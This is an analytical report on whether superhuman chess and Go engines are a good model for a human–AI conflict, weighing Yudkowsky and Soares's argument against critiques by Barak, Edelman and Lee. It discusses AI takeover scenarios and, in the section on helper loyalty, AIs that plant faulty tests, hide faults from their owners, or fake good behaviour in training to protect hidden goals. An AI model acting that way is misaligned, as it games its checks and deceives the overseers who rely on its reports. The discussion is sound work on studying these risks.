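# Chess and Go Engines as a Model for a Conflict Between Humanity and Superhuman AI

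## What the argument from chess and Go engines says

Chess and Go engines are programs that play those games, and the best are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the strongest human players. Writers on the dangers of AI often use them as a model of a conflict between humanity and an AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. A person playing a top engine can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. According to the argument, humanity would be in the same position against a superhuman AI.

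Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the argument its current form in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. On a page titled *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the example of Stockfish 17, a chess engine from 2024. A person would have to play chess at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but not to predict the winner. They apply the same reasoning to AIs that steer events in the real world. The smarter such an AI is, they argue, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

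The claim about games comes first when the argument is set out in steps:

1. A top engine is far better than any human at steering a game of chess or Go toward a win.
2. A person can know this without being able to predict the engine's moves.
3. When one player is far better than the other, the better player almost always wins.
4. So a person can be confident that the engine will win without knowing how.

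The step to AI needs three more lines:

5. An AI could be as far ahead of humanity at steering the real world as an engine is ahead of a human at steering a game.
6. In a conflict between such an AI and humanity, a lead of that size would settle the result just as it does in a game.
7. So humanity could be confident of losing to such an AI without knowing how.

Lines 4 and 7 are about the outcome of the contest and leave the trajectory, the sequence of moves leading to it, unknown. The word "conflict" in line 6 goes beyond what Yudkowsky and Soares write on the page. They write only of AIs reaching "whatever destination they were steering toward", which could in principle be a place where people would be happy to live. The claim that an AI's goals would clash with ours needs separate arguments.

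This report calls people who accept the argument defenders, and those who reject or limit it critics. Critics have little reason to dispute lines 1 to 4, at least for an ordinary game from the normal starting position. Most of the problems are in line 6. How far we can rely on it depends on what makes line 4 so secure, which is easier to understand if we know what an engine does and where the confidently stated numbers about it come from.

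### How an engine picks a move

An engine combines a search through possible continuations with an evaluation that scores any position the search reaches. Stockfish's official FAQ calls the basic form of search minimax. The program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, then evaluates the positions at that depth. It works backward from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst case is least bad. It repeats the search one half-move (one player's turn) deeper each time until it has to move.

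The tree of continuations grows very fast. White has 20 legal first moves, and a typical later position has 30 to 40. At 35 moves a turn, looking ten half-moves ahead means about 2.8 million billion positions, so engines skip most of the tree. If one reply already refutes a move, the engine can ignore the other replies without changing the answer. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that, at best, such cutoffs reduce the number of moves to consider each turn from 35 or so to about six.

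Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are not safe. It discards moves that look poor or searches them less deeply, and it searches forcing lines, such as checks, more deeply. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per turn on average, or about 640 million positions in total. On the best hardware, Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second. As a result of these shortcuts, it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a plain exhaustive search would have found sooner.

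Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand. A knight was worth a little over three pawns and a rook about five, with corrections for factors such as king safety. Since 2023 Stockfish has relied on neural networks instead. According to Stockfish's release notes, its developers trained the latest version's network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had first scored with a rival engine's network. The output tracks the chance of winning, and a score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

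The rival engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), searches far fewer positions and relies on a much larger network. Its design follows AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The network estimates which moves in a position deserve attention (the policy) and who is likely to win (the value). The search simulates many continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best so far. The network starts with random settings and learns through self-play, playing game after game against copies of itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy toward the moves the search favored and the value toward the results of the games.

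DeepMind had earlier combined networks and search in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. KataGo, the engine most important to the evidence about weaknesses, is an open program that uses the same combination. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that KataGo learned with about one-fiftieth of the computation that comparable methods needed. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, an earlier program based on AlphaZero's approach. Its later networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, compared with about 500 for that first run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. Researchers measure how much such an engine searches in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

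In their standard form, none of these programs models the particular person it is playing. They look for moves that hold up against very good replies, which is right in a level game against a strong opponent but less obviously right in other situations.

### What the ratings predict

"Far better" in line 3 has a precise meaning in chess, thanks to the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments. Ratings turn into predictions through one formula:

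$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

$E$ is the player's expected score, the average number of points per game, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. It depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 rating points gives the stronger player about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every further 400 rating points divides the weaker player's expected score by roughly ten.

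A casual player rated 1100 trails an engine rated 3549 by 2449 points. The exponent is about 6.12, so the player's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. The best case for humanity is Magnus Carlsen, who reached 2882 in May 2014, a record at the time. At that rating, he would trail an engine rated 3700 by 818 points. The exponent would be about 2.05, and his expected score would be about 1 in 110.

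These are scores, which count a draw as half a win, and not chances of winning. A score of 1 in 110 could mean one win and no draws in 110 games, or one draw in every 55 games and no wins. The second is much more plausible against an engine, so Carlsen's chance of winning a game would be well below 1 in 110.

Draws also limit what ratings can show. Top engines of similar strength now draw nearly every game they play from a balanced opening. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, one engine beats another by 19 wins to 2 with 79 draws, a crushing result that the rating formula converts to a gap of only about 60 points. Regan points out that draws may even put a ceiling on chess ratings. Suppose today's best engine could draw 2% of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. Its expected score would then never fall below 0.01, so no opponent could be rated more than about 800 points above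 it. The same limit would apply to a grandmaster who could reliably draw one game in fifty against any engine.

### How far to trust the numbers

As of December 2026, the strongest chess engine is Stockfish 19, which came out in September. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17, the version used in the argument. A development version had already won the main engine championship in April, beating the newcomer Reckless 59 to 41. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this win as Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row.

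Stockfish's rating depends on which list is used. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against each other, rated it at about 3650 in November 2026 on its main list for slower games. Two months earlier, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one of the group's other lists and 4093 on another, where the engine Reckless was 8 points ahead of it. Both of those lists use shuffled starting positions. With Carlsen's rating held at 2882, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 1 point in 84 games against an engine rated 3650 and about 1 point in 1,070 games against one rated 4093.

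In *Real engine ELO*, a discussion on an online forum for chess programmers, the engine tester John Kominek replied to De Billoëz (2026) and explained why such gaps need not be errors. Each list is a separate pool of players. Ratings within a pool fairly reflect who beats whom, but without games between pools, their scales can drift apart. The problem is worse between engines and people. Regan counts only a few hundred games over 40 years in notable matches between humans and computers under tournament conditions. The Stockfish developers consider a rating on the human scale almost impossible to obtain now, because a human would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against the engine.

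Rating gaps from games between engines are also known to be stretched compared with gaps between people. Two engines of similar design analyse positions in much the same way, so one that searches a half-move deeper beats the other very regularly. The extra half-move matters less against a human, who could not match the engine's calculation even without it. In *Engine vs. engine rating difference*, an exchange that began with a question from Đošić (2022), an extra half-move was worth 160 to 170 points between two settings of the engine Komodo, and an estimated 114 in human terms. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop Komodo, answered that cutting the gaps on engine lists by 25% was still reasonably close to the truth for most engines rated above 2000.

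Kaufman has also tried to measure the effect. For his *Humanized Engine Rating List*, he needed an opponent that makes mistakes the way people do, so he used Leela on an ordinary processor, where it examines only about ten positions a second and occasionally blunders in fast games. Matches of 200 games against this version of Leela gave a much narrower spread of ratings.

Here is what the 25% rule does to the two cases, if it is applied, rather crudely, to the whole gap between human and engine:

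| Player and engine | Gap | Expected score | Expected score with the gap cut by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 against 3549 | 2449 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 39,000 |
| 2882 against 3700 | 818 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 35 |

The casual player's chances improve more than thirtyfold but remain hopeless, while Carlsen's improve threefold, to about two draws in 35 games. Kaufman's rule is rough, and he cautioned that the better judgment of neural-network engines seems to help them more against people than against other engines, which would lower the human's chances. Kominek noted that even among humans, the stronger player tends to do worse than the formula predicts when the gap is very wide.

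So the figure of 1 in 1.3 million deserves little trust. Nobody has played the games that could confirm it, and the engine is surely more likely than that to crash mid-game. But line 3 does not depend on the exact figure. After every reasonable correction, the engine is still a heavy favorite against the best human player in history, and almost certain to beat everyone else, in a level game under normal rules.

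### What kind of game this is

Those corrections all concern chess itself. Line 6 extends the argument beyond chess, and three terms from game theory help describe what may not carry over.

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, which means that every player sees the whole state of the game at all times. Poker is not, because some cards are hidden. Chess and Go also have no dice, so luck enters only through the players' own mistakes. But players can see the whole position and still be far from understanding it. The rules of chess fit on a postcard, as Regan observes, while the tables of perfect play for positions with at most seven of the game's 32 pieces fill 140 terabytes.

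Chess and Go are zero-sum games, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In chess the two scores always add up to one point, so the players have nothing to bargain over.

The action space is the set of moves open to a player. It contains 20 moves at the start of a chess game and 361 on an empty Go board, and a beginner with a rulebook can list them all.

The games behind line 4 have a number of features in common, and the confidence might rest on any of them:

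- Equal starting forces: the two sides begin with the same pieces, or in Go with an empty board.
- Tested strength: thousands of games stand behind the engine's rating.
- Fixed rules: neither player can change them during the game.
- Limited moves: every turn offers a known list of legal options.
- Full information: both players see the entire position, and chance plays no part.
- Opposed interests: no result is better for both players than another.
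- A clear win condition: the players agree beforehand on what counts as winning.
- A long record: people have played against engines for decades and know how the games ended.

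## The case that the winner can be known without the moves

According to line 4 of the argument, a person can be confident of who will win without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky worked out how this is possible, even though the moves alone determine the result of a chess game, in essays from 2008. Defenders of the argument still rely on his reasoning.

### Kasparov and Mr. G

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985 to 2000, and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the title. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only predict either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find himself. He would therefore make the same prediction for both players in any given position. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and if that belief means anything, it should lead him to expect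 something different.

Yudkowsky's forecast of how the game ends does differ. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. The forecast doesn't specify the final position of the pieces, but it can still turn out false. If Mr. G won seven games out of ten, Yudkowsky would have to admit a mistake, and he could notice it without any skill at chess.

He also gives an everyday example. You are visiting a city you don't know, and a local friend drives you to the airport. You have no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each intersection, but even before you get in, you are confident that you will arrive at the airport. You would make the same forecast if your friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

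What you know about your friend lets you predict where the journey will end, but not the turns along the way. Other shortcuts in prediction also cover the steps in between. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. You know that it will show heads after 100 minutes without picturing every flip, and you can use the same rule to work out what it shows after 37 minutes or at any other time.

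Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses its title term for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result it will bring about. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with artificially raised intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that the world after such a change would be beyond our understanding. Arbital agrees that we may be unable to predict a more capable agent's actions, but holds that we may still know what they will lead to.

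The claim about actions has a simple proof. If you knew every move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. That is correct in principle, but it would take far too long. At one position a second, a person would need almost 16 years to check the 500 million positions that Stockfish can search in one second.

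### RandomBlue

Unpredictability is not a sign of strength, however. A player who picks moves by rolling dice is also hard to predict, and almost anyone can beat one. Our confidence in Kasparov or Deep Blue must therefore come from something other than our failure to guess their moves. A thought experiment on Arbital separates unpredictability from strength.

Suppose that you are playing Deep Blue and that before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal option. We can assume your forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the moves you label 10% occur about one time in ten. This takes no special talent, because if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you could give each of them 5%. Now suppose you play a program called RandomBlue instead, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue. In any position, your forecast for the next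 move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

You expect to beat RandomBlue because its only knowledge of chess is yours, and it uses that knowledge worse than you do. In each position, you would play the move you think best. RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expected Deep Blue to, and sometimes it plays a move you considered dreadful. If you assign a total probability of 5% on each turn to moves that are actually blunders, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one blunder over 40 moves.

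A surprising move also means something different from each opponent. Suppose you think move A would give your opponent a 60% chance of winning, while move B would lose a knight for nothing and leave only a 10% chance. Your opponent plays B. If it is Deep Blue, it chose B because it rated B above every other move. You may have overrated A, but B had to beat all the alternatives, so it is more likely that B is very strong for a reason you have missed and that you are in more trouble than you thought. If it is RandomBlue, it happened to draw an unlikely move, so B is still as bad as it looks and you can take the knight.

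A surprising move by Deep Blue is bad news only because you trust its estimates more than your own. If a beginner made the same move, it would probably be a blunder.

All this seems to break the rules of probability. If the moves settle the result, then forecasts of the moves should settle the forecast of the result. For RandomBlue, they do:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{g \in W} \ \prod_{t} p(m_t \mid s_t)$$

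Here $W$ is the set of all complete games that RandomBlue wins, and $p(m_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability you give to move $m_t$ in position $s_t$, for both players. You multiply the move probabilities within each game, then add the products for all the games in $W$. Nobody can compute this sum, because with 35 options a turn and 40 moves by each player, it covers about $10^{123}$ games.

The formula fails for Deep Blue because it treats your errors in different positions as unrelated. They are related because Deep Blue can usually tell which move is best when you can't, so it tends to choose the better moves among those you can't rank. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules would already know which moves win and would put nearly all the probability on the ones Deep Blue was going to play. A RandomBlue built from those forecasts would be about as strong as Deep Blue, and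 the puzzle would disappear.

The gap between the two opponents comes from what you don't know about chess. If Anyone Builds It describes this, in a footnote to its page on Stockfish, as ignorance of a vast structure of possible games. The rules determine the whole structure, but nobody, including Stockfish, knows all of it. A stronger player knows more of it than you do, and when their move surprises you, you learn a new consequence of rules you already knew.

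### Ten turning points

Suppose your opponent has a winning position but must choose correctly at ten turning points to keep it. At each one, two moves look equally good to you, but only one preserves the win. An opponent who chooses between them at random keeps the win with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. An opponent who finds the right move 99% of the time keeps it with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90.

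With either opponent, you can only give each of the two options at a turning point a 50% chance, so your chance of guessing all ten choices correctly is 1 in 1,024. But the second opponent is over 900 times as likely to win as the first.

You also learn more from watching the skilled opponent. When it picks the left-hand move, you can be 99% sure that move was right, but when the random chooser picks it, you learn nothing about which move was right. If you could work out the right move yourself, you would forecast a 99% chance that the skilled opponent would play it. A program that drew its moves from that forecast would also survive with probability 0.90, so the puzzle again depends on your being unable to calculate the right move.

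Small differences in skill add up quickly over ten choices:

| Chance of the right move each time | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 |

Real positions are more complicated, with many possible moves and mistakes of every size. Regan's slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describe his statistical model of how people choose among these moves. In the model, the probability of a move depends on its value compared with the alternatives and on the player's Elo rating. Strength in this sense is a tendency that affects every move, so it shows much more clearly in results than in any single move.

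The example understates the skilled player's chances in one way, because it assumes that a single mistake loses the win for good, when human opponents make mistakes too. Suppose that after the skilled player's mistake you face the same kind of choice each turn, guess at random, and give the win back whenever you guess wrong. The skilled player's chance of holding the win after ten rounds then rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

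The result depends heavily on there being ten turning points. With only one, the random chooser would survive half the time and the expert 99% of the time, which is a large advantage but far from a certainty. A chess game gives the better player dozens of chances to outplay the opponent. To be as confident about a conflict with AI, a defender of the argument needs the conflict to depend on many decisions, or on a few that people would nearly always get wrong.

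### What the inference needs

Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that to predict a friend will drive you to the airport in time for your flight, you must know that the friend wants you to catch it, plans well enough to get you there, and knows enough about the city. The last condition depends on both the friend and the city, since someone who drives superbly around London might get lost in Tokyo. The forecast takes little knowledge because you can know that your friend knows the city without knowing anything about its streets yourself.

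Inferring the winner of a game or conflict without knowing the moves requires that a player has a known goal, enough ability for the setting, and room to use that ability.

You can predict little about the result from ability unless you also know the goal. If your friend secretly wanted you to stay another week, their skill at planning would make you more likely to miss the flight. A grandmaster who has taken a bribe to lose will lose as predictably as an honest one wins. A chess engine's goal is easy to know because its programmers built the search around winning. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to say that Stockfish "wants" to win. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their explanation, which is that it defends its pieces, lays traps, takes advantage of openings and ends up winning, whether or not it feels anything.

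It is much less clear that anyone would know a superhuman AI's goal. But according to Arbital, we can sometimes predict what an agent will do along the way without knowing what it finally wants. If we found a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could tell that it was built to move energy around efficiently, even if we didn't know what the energy was for. In the same way, defenders expect an AI in a conflict with humanity to try not to lose, because losing would get in the way of almost any goal. Line 6 starts from a conflict, so this prediction is enough, although "not losing" is a less definite target than checkmate.

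How much ability is enough depends on the opposition. A modest club player can reliably beat a beginner but not another club player. In chess, the rating gap can be used to judge whether a player is strong enough. A driver may have nobody trying to stop them, so ordinary ability is enough.

Room is the requirement people most easily take for granted. The best driver can't get you to an airport an hour away in ten minutes. A chess engine with only its king left can't checkmate its opponent. Extra skill also gains nothing in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, which an ordinary adult can play perfectly, and Arbital makes the same exception. A level game of chess gives the better player plenty of room, so defenders can assume the requirement is met there, but they have to argue that a real conflict meets it too.

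The forecast is also no more certain than the requirements behind it. If you are 95% sure of each of the three requirements, your doubts about them are unrelated, and the AI can win only if all three hold, then you can be at most 86% sure that it will win. For Stockfish in a normal game, all three are close to certain, which is why line 4 is so hard to dispute.

### The thermostat and the pinball

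Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* soon pointed out that things much simpler than Kasparov also reach predictable ends by unpredictable paths. Two of their examples support opposite conclusions.

A commenter called Richard gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature as far ahead as you like, but not when the heating will switch on and off, because that depends on the weather and on how many people and computers are in the room. At best you can say that it will run more at night than by day. Richard argued that Kasparov and the driver are doing the same thing, acting in whatever way will work at that moment. You can't predict their actions because you can't predict their circumstances, but they will keep adjusting what they do until they get the result.

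This shows that the pattern is not mysterious and does not require great intelligence. If anything, the inference is stronger, because there is now a mechanism that explains why it works. The thermostat meets the same three requirements. It has a target, it can detect and correct errors, and it can keep the room warm only if the boiler is powerful enough for the weather.

Richard's comment also shows where our confidence comes from. We can predict what the thermostat will do because we know its mechanism. We know almost nothing about how Kasparov finds his moves, so Richard relied on Kasparov's record of beating other masters. That works for Kasparov, but an AI that had never fought humanity would have no such record, so we would have to infer its ability from its performance at other things.

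Richard also thought that Yudkowsky exaggerated the contrast with ordinary prediction. *Belief in Intelligence* says that to predict the planets precisely, we start with where they are now and run a model forward step by step. Richard replied that astronomers can instead calculate the parameters of each orbit and use them to find a future position directly, with corrections for the pull of other planets. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make predicting the planets more like predicting the driver, because a formula for an orbit, like the rule for the coin, gives the position on every date along the way.

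A commenter called Nominull gave the example of a pinball machine. You would have great trouble calculating the ball's path off the bumpers, but you know that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Nominull asked whether gravity was really such a genius.

One commenter imagined a simplified machine, a set of tubes with junctions where the ball falls left or right at random. The odds at each junction are enough to show that the ball will reach the bottom. But the odds of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to show that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

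The RandomBlue experiment works as a general test. If you replace each bounce of the pinball with a random draw from your forecast for that bounce, the ball still ends up in the hole. If you replace the thermostat with a switch that turns the heating on and off at random, using the odds you would have given for each minute, the room will no longer stay at 20°C when the weather changes or guests arrive. By this test, the thermostat, unlike the pinball, belongs with Kasparov and the driver.

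The difference also appears when there is an obstacle. The ball comes to rest somewhere else if you cover the hole, but your friend takes another road to the same destination if the police close one. One reply pointed out that water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer drop on the other side. Chess players accept that kind of temporary loss whenever they sacrifice a piece. In a conflict, the weaker side puts all its effort into creating obstacles, so an argument about who will win has to be about processes that find a way around them.

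Nominull's objection therefore does establish that a predictable end reached by an unpredictable path is no evidence of skill. To get to line 7, a defender must also show that something steers toward that end.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't always distinguish the two patterns. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, they compare the arrival of superhuman AI to an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but the ice will melt. This is a pinball kind of forecast. It may suit the claim that somebody will eventually build such an AI, since many companies are pushing in that direction, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI would win a conflict, because melting ice involves no opponents trying to outwit each other.

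A good human pinball player can't calculate the bounces either, but can keep the ball in play far longer than it would last if left alone. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a later essay that also used the example of pinball, explained that experts try to keep the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the chaotic parts of the table. So a capable agent doesn't have to predict everything to get its way, because it can often arrange the situation so that what it can't predict matters less. How far this works depends on the table, and even experts eventually lose the ball.

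### From chess to AI

In 2008 Yudkowsky used the chess example to explain what intelligence is, and he drew a rather hopeful conclusion from it. *Belief in Intelligence* ends with "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", a term for superhuman AI that does what is good for people. Nobody could check in advance everything such an AI would do. But if we can know where a process will end up without knowing its steps, the AI's builders might be able to know that it would turn out well. Yudkowsky hoped to obtain unusually precise knowledge of this kind.

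The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goals conflict with ours, but the result is much grimmer. Some writers put more emphasis on the unpredictability of the AI's actions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presented this unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety and used a 2008 sentence by Yudkowsky as an epigraph. Yudkowsky himself emphasized the outcome in his public statements in 2023.

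The first was an article for TIME in March of that year. Other researchers had just published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and Yudkowsky argued that this was far too little. He wrote that if humanity faced an opposed superhuman intelligence, the likely result was "a total loss". He compared this to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus (an early relative of humans) fighting Homo sapiens.

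Only the chess comparison isolates skill. The child and Stockfish have the same pieces, but an army from the 21st century would bring aircraft and machine guns, and would win even with mediocre generals. The other two comparisons show what happens when a difference in ability has had time to become a difference in technology. It is reasonable to expect a superhuman AI to develop better technology if it had the chance. Whether it would get that chance before people could stop it depends on how much room it had to act, and relying on the comparisons means assuming it would have enough.

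In a TED talk the same year, Yudkowsky explicitly applied the Stockfish argument to a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI. When the host pressed him for one or two ways an AI might destroy humanity, he began with the chess program again, then asked the audience to imagine sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might manage to build it, but they would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

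When you play Stockfish, you know the rules and can't foresee all their consequences, but the craftsmen don't know the rule itself. If useful laws of nature or facts about how brains work remain to be discovered, a superhuman AI might have options that people couldn't list even in principle, and its advantage would be greater than any engine's. But Stockfish is no evidence that such laws exist or that an AI could find them quickly. That evidence has to come from the history of science and technology.

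The 2025 book's argument has the same structure. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting how an AI would defeat humanity is a hard call, like predicting Stockfish's next move, but they consider it an easy call that the AI would win. Kraus quotes another of their comparisons, in which a cavalry regiment from 1825 faces the firepower of a modern military. The two sides again differ in technology rather than skill.

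AI Frontiers also reports that the authors extend their confidence to an AI only about as clever as a "moderately genius human". The chess example hardly helps here, because an engine exactly as good as its opponent would win no more often than it lost. They argue instead that such an AI could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest, and that its copies would all pursue the same goal. These advantages in numbers and speed could well be decisive, but a defender who appeals to them is no longer arguing that a gap in skill would decide the outcome.

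People who hear that AI could defeat humanity usually ask how, and if the answer sounds weak, they conclude that the danger is too. Defenders also use the chess case to respond to this. A weak player's guess at how Stockfish will win is likely to be weak, they argue, but refuting the guess doesn't keep the player from losing. *Stop AI Now* applies this to policy, using the example of a much better chess player. It objects that work on AI risk increasingly concentrates on obvious dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves out risks that nobody has thought of. If the argument is right, safeguards against every plan that people can think of might still not stop the one that a superhuman AI would use.

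That answer is sound, within limits. A critic can't refute line 6 by finding flaws in one imagined takeover, such as the book's three-chapter story. But the fact that nobody can name the AI's plan doesn't support line 6, since nobody can name RandomBlue's plan either. The answer also leaves room for safeguards that don't depend on guessing the plan. Taking away Stockfish's queen before the game starts, for example, makes all of its plans worse, even though you can't predict its next move.

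## The case that a real conflict is not like a board game

A person playing Stockfish has only their own brain to rely on, and in chess, seeing further ahead is nearly always an advantage. Critics expect a conflict with a superhuman AI to differ in both respects. The broadest argument of this kind is in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They argue that people would use AI tools of their own, and that large societies are too chaotic for an AI to benefit from "three-dimensional chess", their name for strategies too deep for humans to follow.

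They assume that one AI system will someday far outperform all of today's humans in many fields, and they expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that an AI could carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that these abilities would let it defeat humanity.

### People with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. A short-term goal has a result that people can judge on its own merits, such as winning a chess game, designing a bridge or writing software that passes its tests. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world or making a company as valuable as possible over the next decade, requires planning that spans years and involves many other actors, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until someone has tried it.

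Barak and Edelman argue that an AI takeover would require AIs with long-term goals to be the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with AIs that had short-term goals and were about as good. Barak and Edelman compare two competing firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The relevant gap is the second firm's lead over the first, which could be much smaller than an AI's lead over a person working alone.

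A person can compete with a chess engine by using another engine. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee writes that a player who doesn't want to be humiliated by an engine can run their own copy, play the moves it recommends, and have about a 50/50 chance. A slightly weaker engine would do nearly as well, so a beginner who copied the second-best engine would be a far stronger opponent than the best human player in history. Reckless took 41 of the 100 points in its championship match against Stockfish, and by the Elo formula, Stockfish 18 would score about 0.44 points a game against Stockfish 19.

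Lee thinks the best AI will not become dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI, because he expects that rival companies will catch up with any leading model within months and that people will be able to copy a model and give the copy different goals.

The assisted human's chances depend on how far the best AI is ahead of the next one. With a lead of 800 rating points, the human would score only about 1 point in 100 games. A lead of a few months could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. At that pace, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

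The problem with Lee's example is that the human has stopped playing. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines alone in the "advanced chess" tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. If a conflict with AI went the same way, people could keep up only by doing what their AI told them, and the outcome would depend on whether it was really on their side.

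### Whether the helpers stay loyal

Barak and Edelman expect short-term AIs to be safe helpers because of how they learn. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future code could plant a faulty test, get one bad mark for it, and then get easy good marks from then on. They argue that it would have no tendency to do this if its training rewarded each task separately, since that training would not reward a sacrifice now for gains later. They say the language model GPT-3 already behaves this way. It was trained to predict the next word, and a text that repeats "blah" forever becomes very easy to predict after the first ten or so. Writing such text would bring a few bad scores followed by an endless run of good ones, but GPT-3 doesn't write like that.

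When Barak and Edelman presented the essay to AI safety researchers, some described two ways this could fail. First, an AI that happened to pick up an unrelated long-term goal would perform well in training to protect that goal, since training changes an AI that performs badly. Its behavior in training would look the same as a loyal helper's. The second problem comes from rewarding results. A business that rewards its AI for software that appears to work also rewards it for hiding faults. If the business finds the hidden faults weeks later and trains the AI on them, the AI may become honest, or it may learn to plan further ahead and hide them better. One commenter guessed a 25% chance of serious trouble from the unrelated goals and a 40% chance from the rewards.

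One answer was that businesses would have good reason to act against deception, since an AI that deceives its owner costs money, just as a dishonest employee does. Another was that a few disloyal AIs wouldn't be enough, because people would have no usable help only if their AIs deceived them almost every time. The point about numbers is fair, but people would also need to know which of their AIs to trust.

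Barak and Edelman's best argument against the board game comparison is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A person can confirm that a program passes its tests, or that a security flaw is real, without being able to write the program or find the flaw. They hope that short-term AIs will help people build many more systems that are mathematically proven secure. A critic objected that such a proof covers only what its model describes, so an attacker could still get in through a hardware fault. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep racing to find security holes first, as they do today, with AI helping both sides. The argument about checking seems right for computer security, where a patch either closes the hole or doesn't, but advice on how to win a long conflict is much harder to check.

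### The prediction horizon

The essay's other main claim is about the game itself. Barak and Edelman explain it with a "cartoon" of how hard it is to predict events at different distances in time. Events in the near future take little skill to predict. Later events are more uncertain, and predicting them as well as possible takes more data and skill. Beyond some horizon, the system becomes unpredictable, and extra intelligence doesn't help because the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

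They compare a real conflict to the weather. Large numerical simulations forecast better than much simpler methods for days to weeks ahead, but they lose that advantage further out because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the error would take about ten more doublings to reach the same size.

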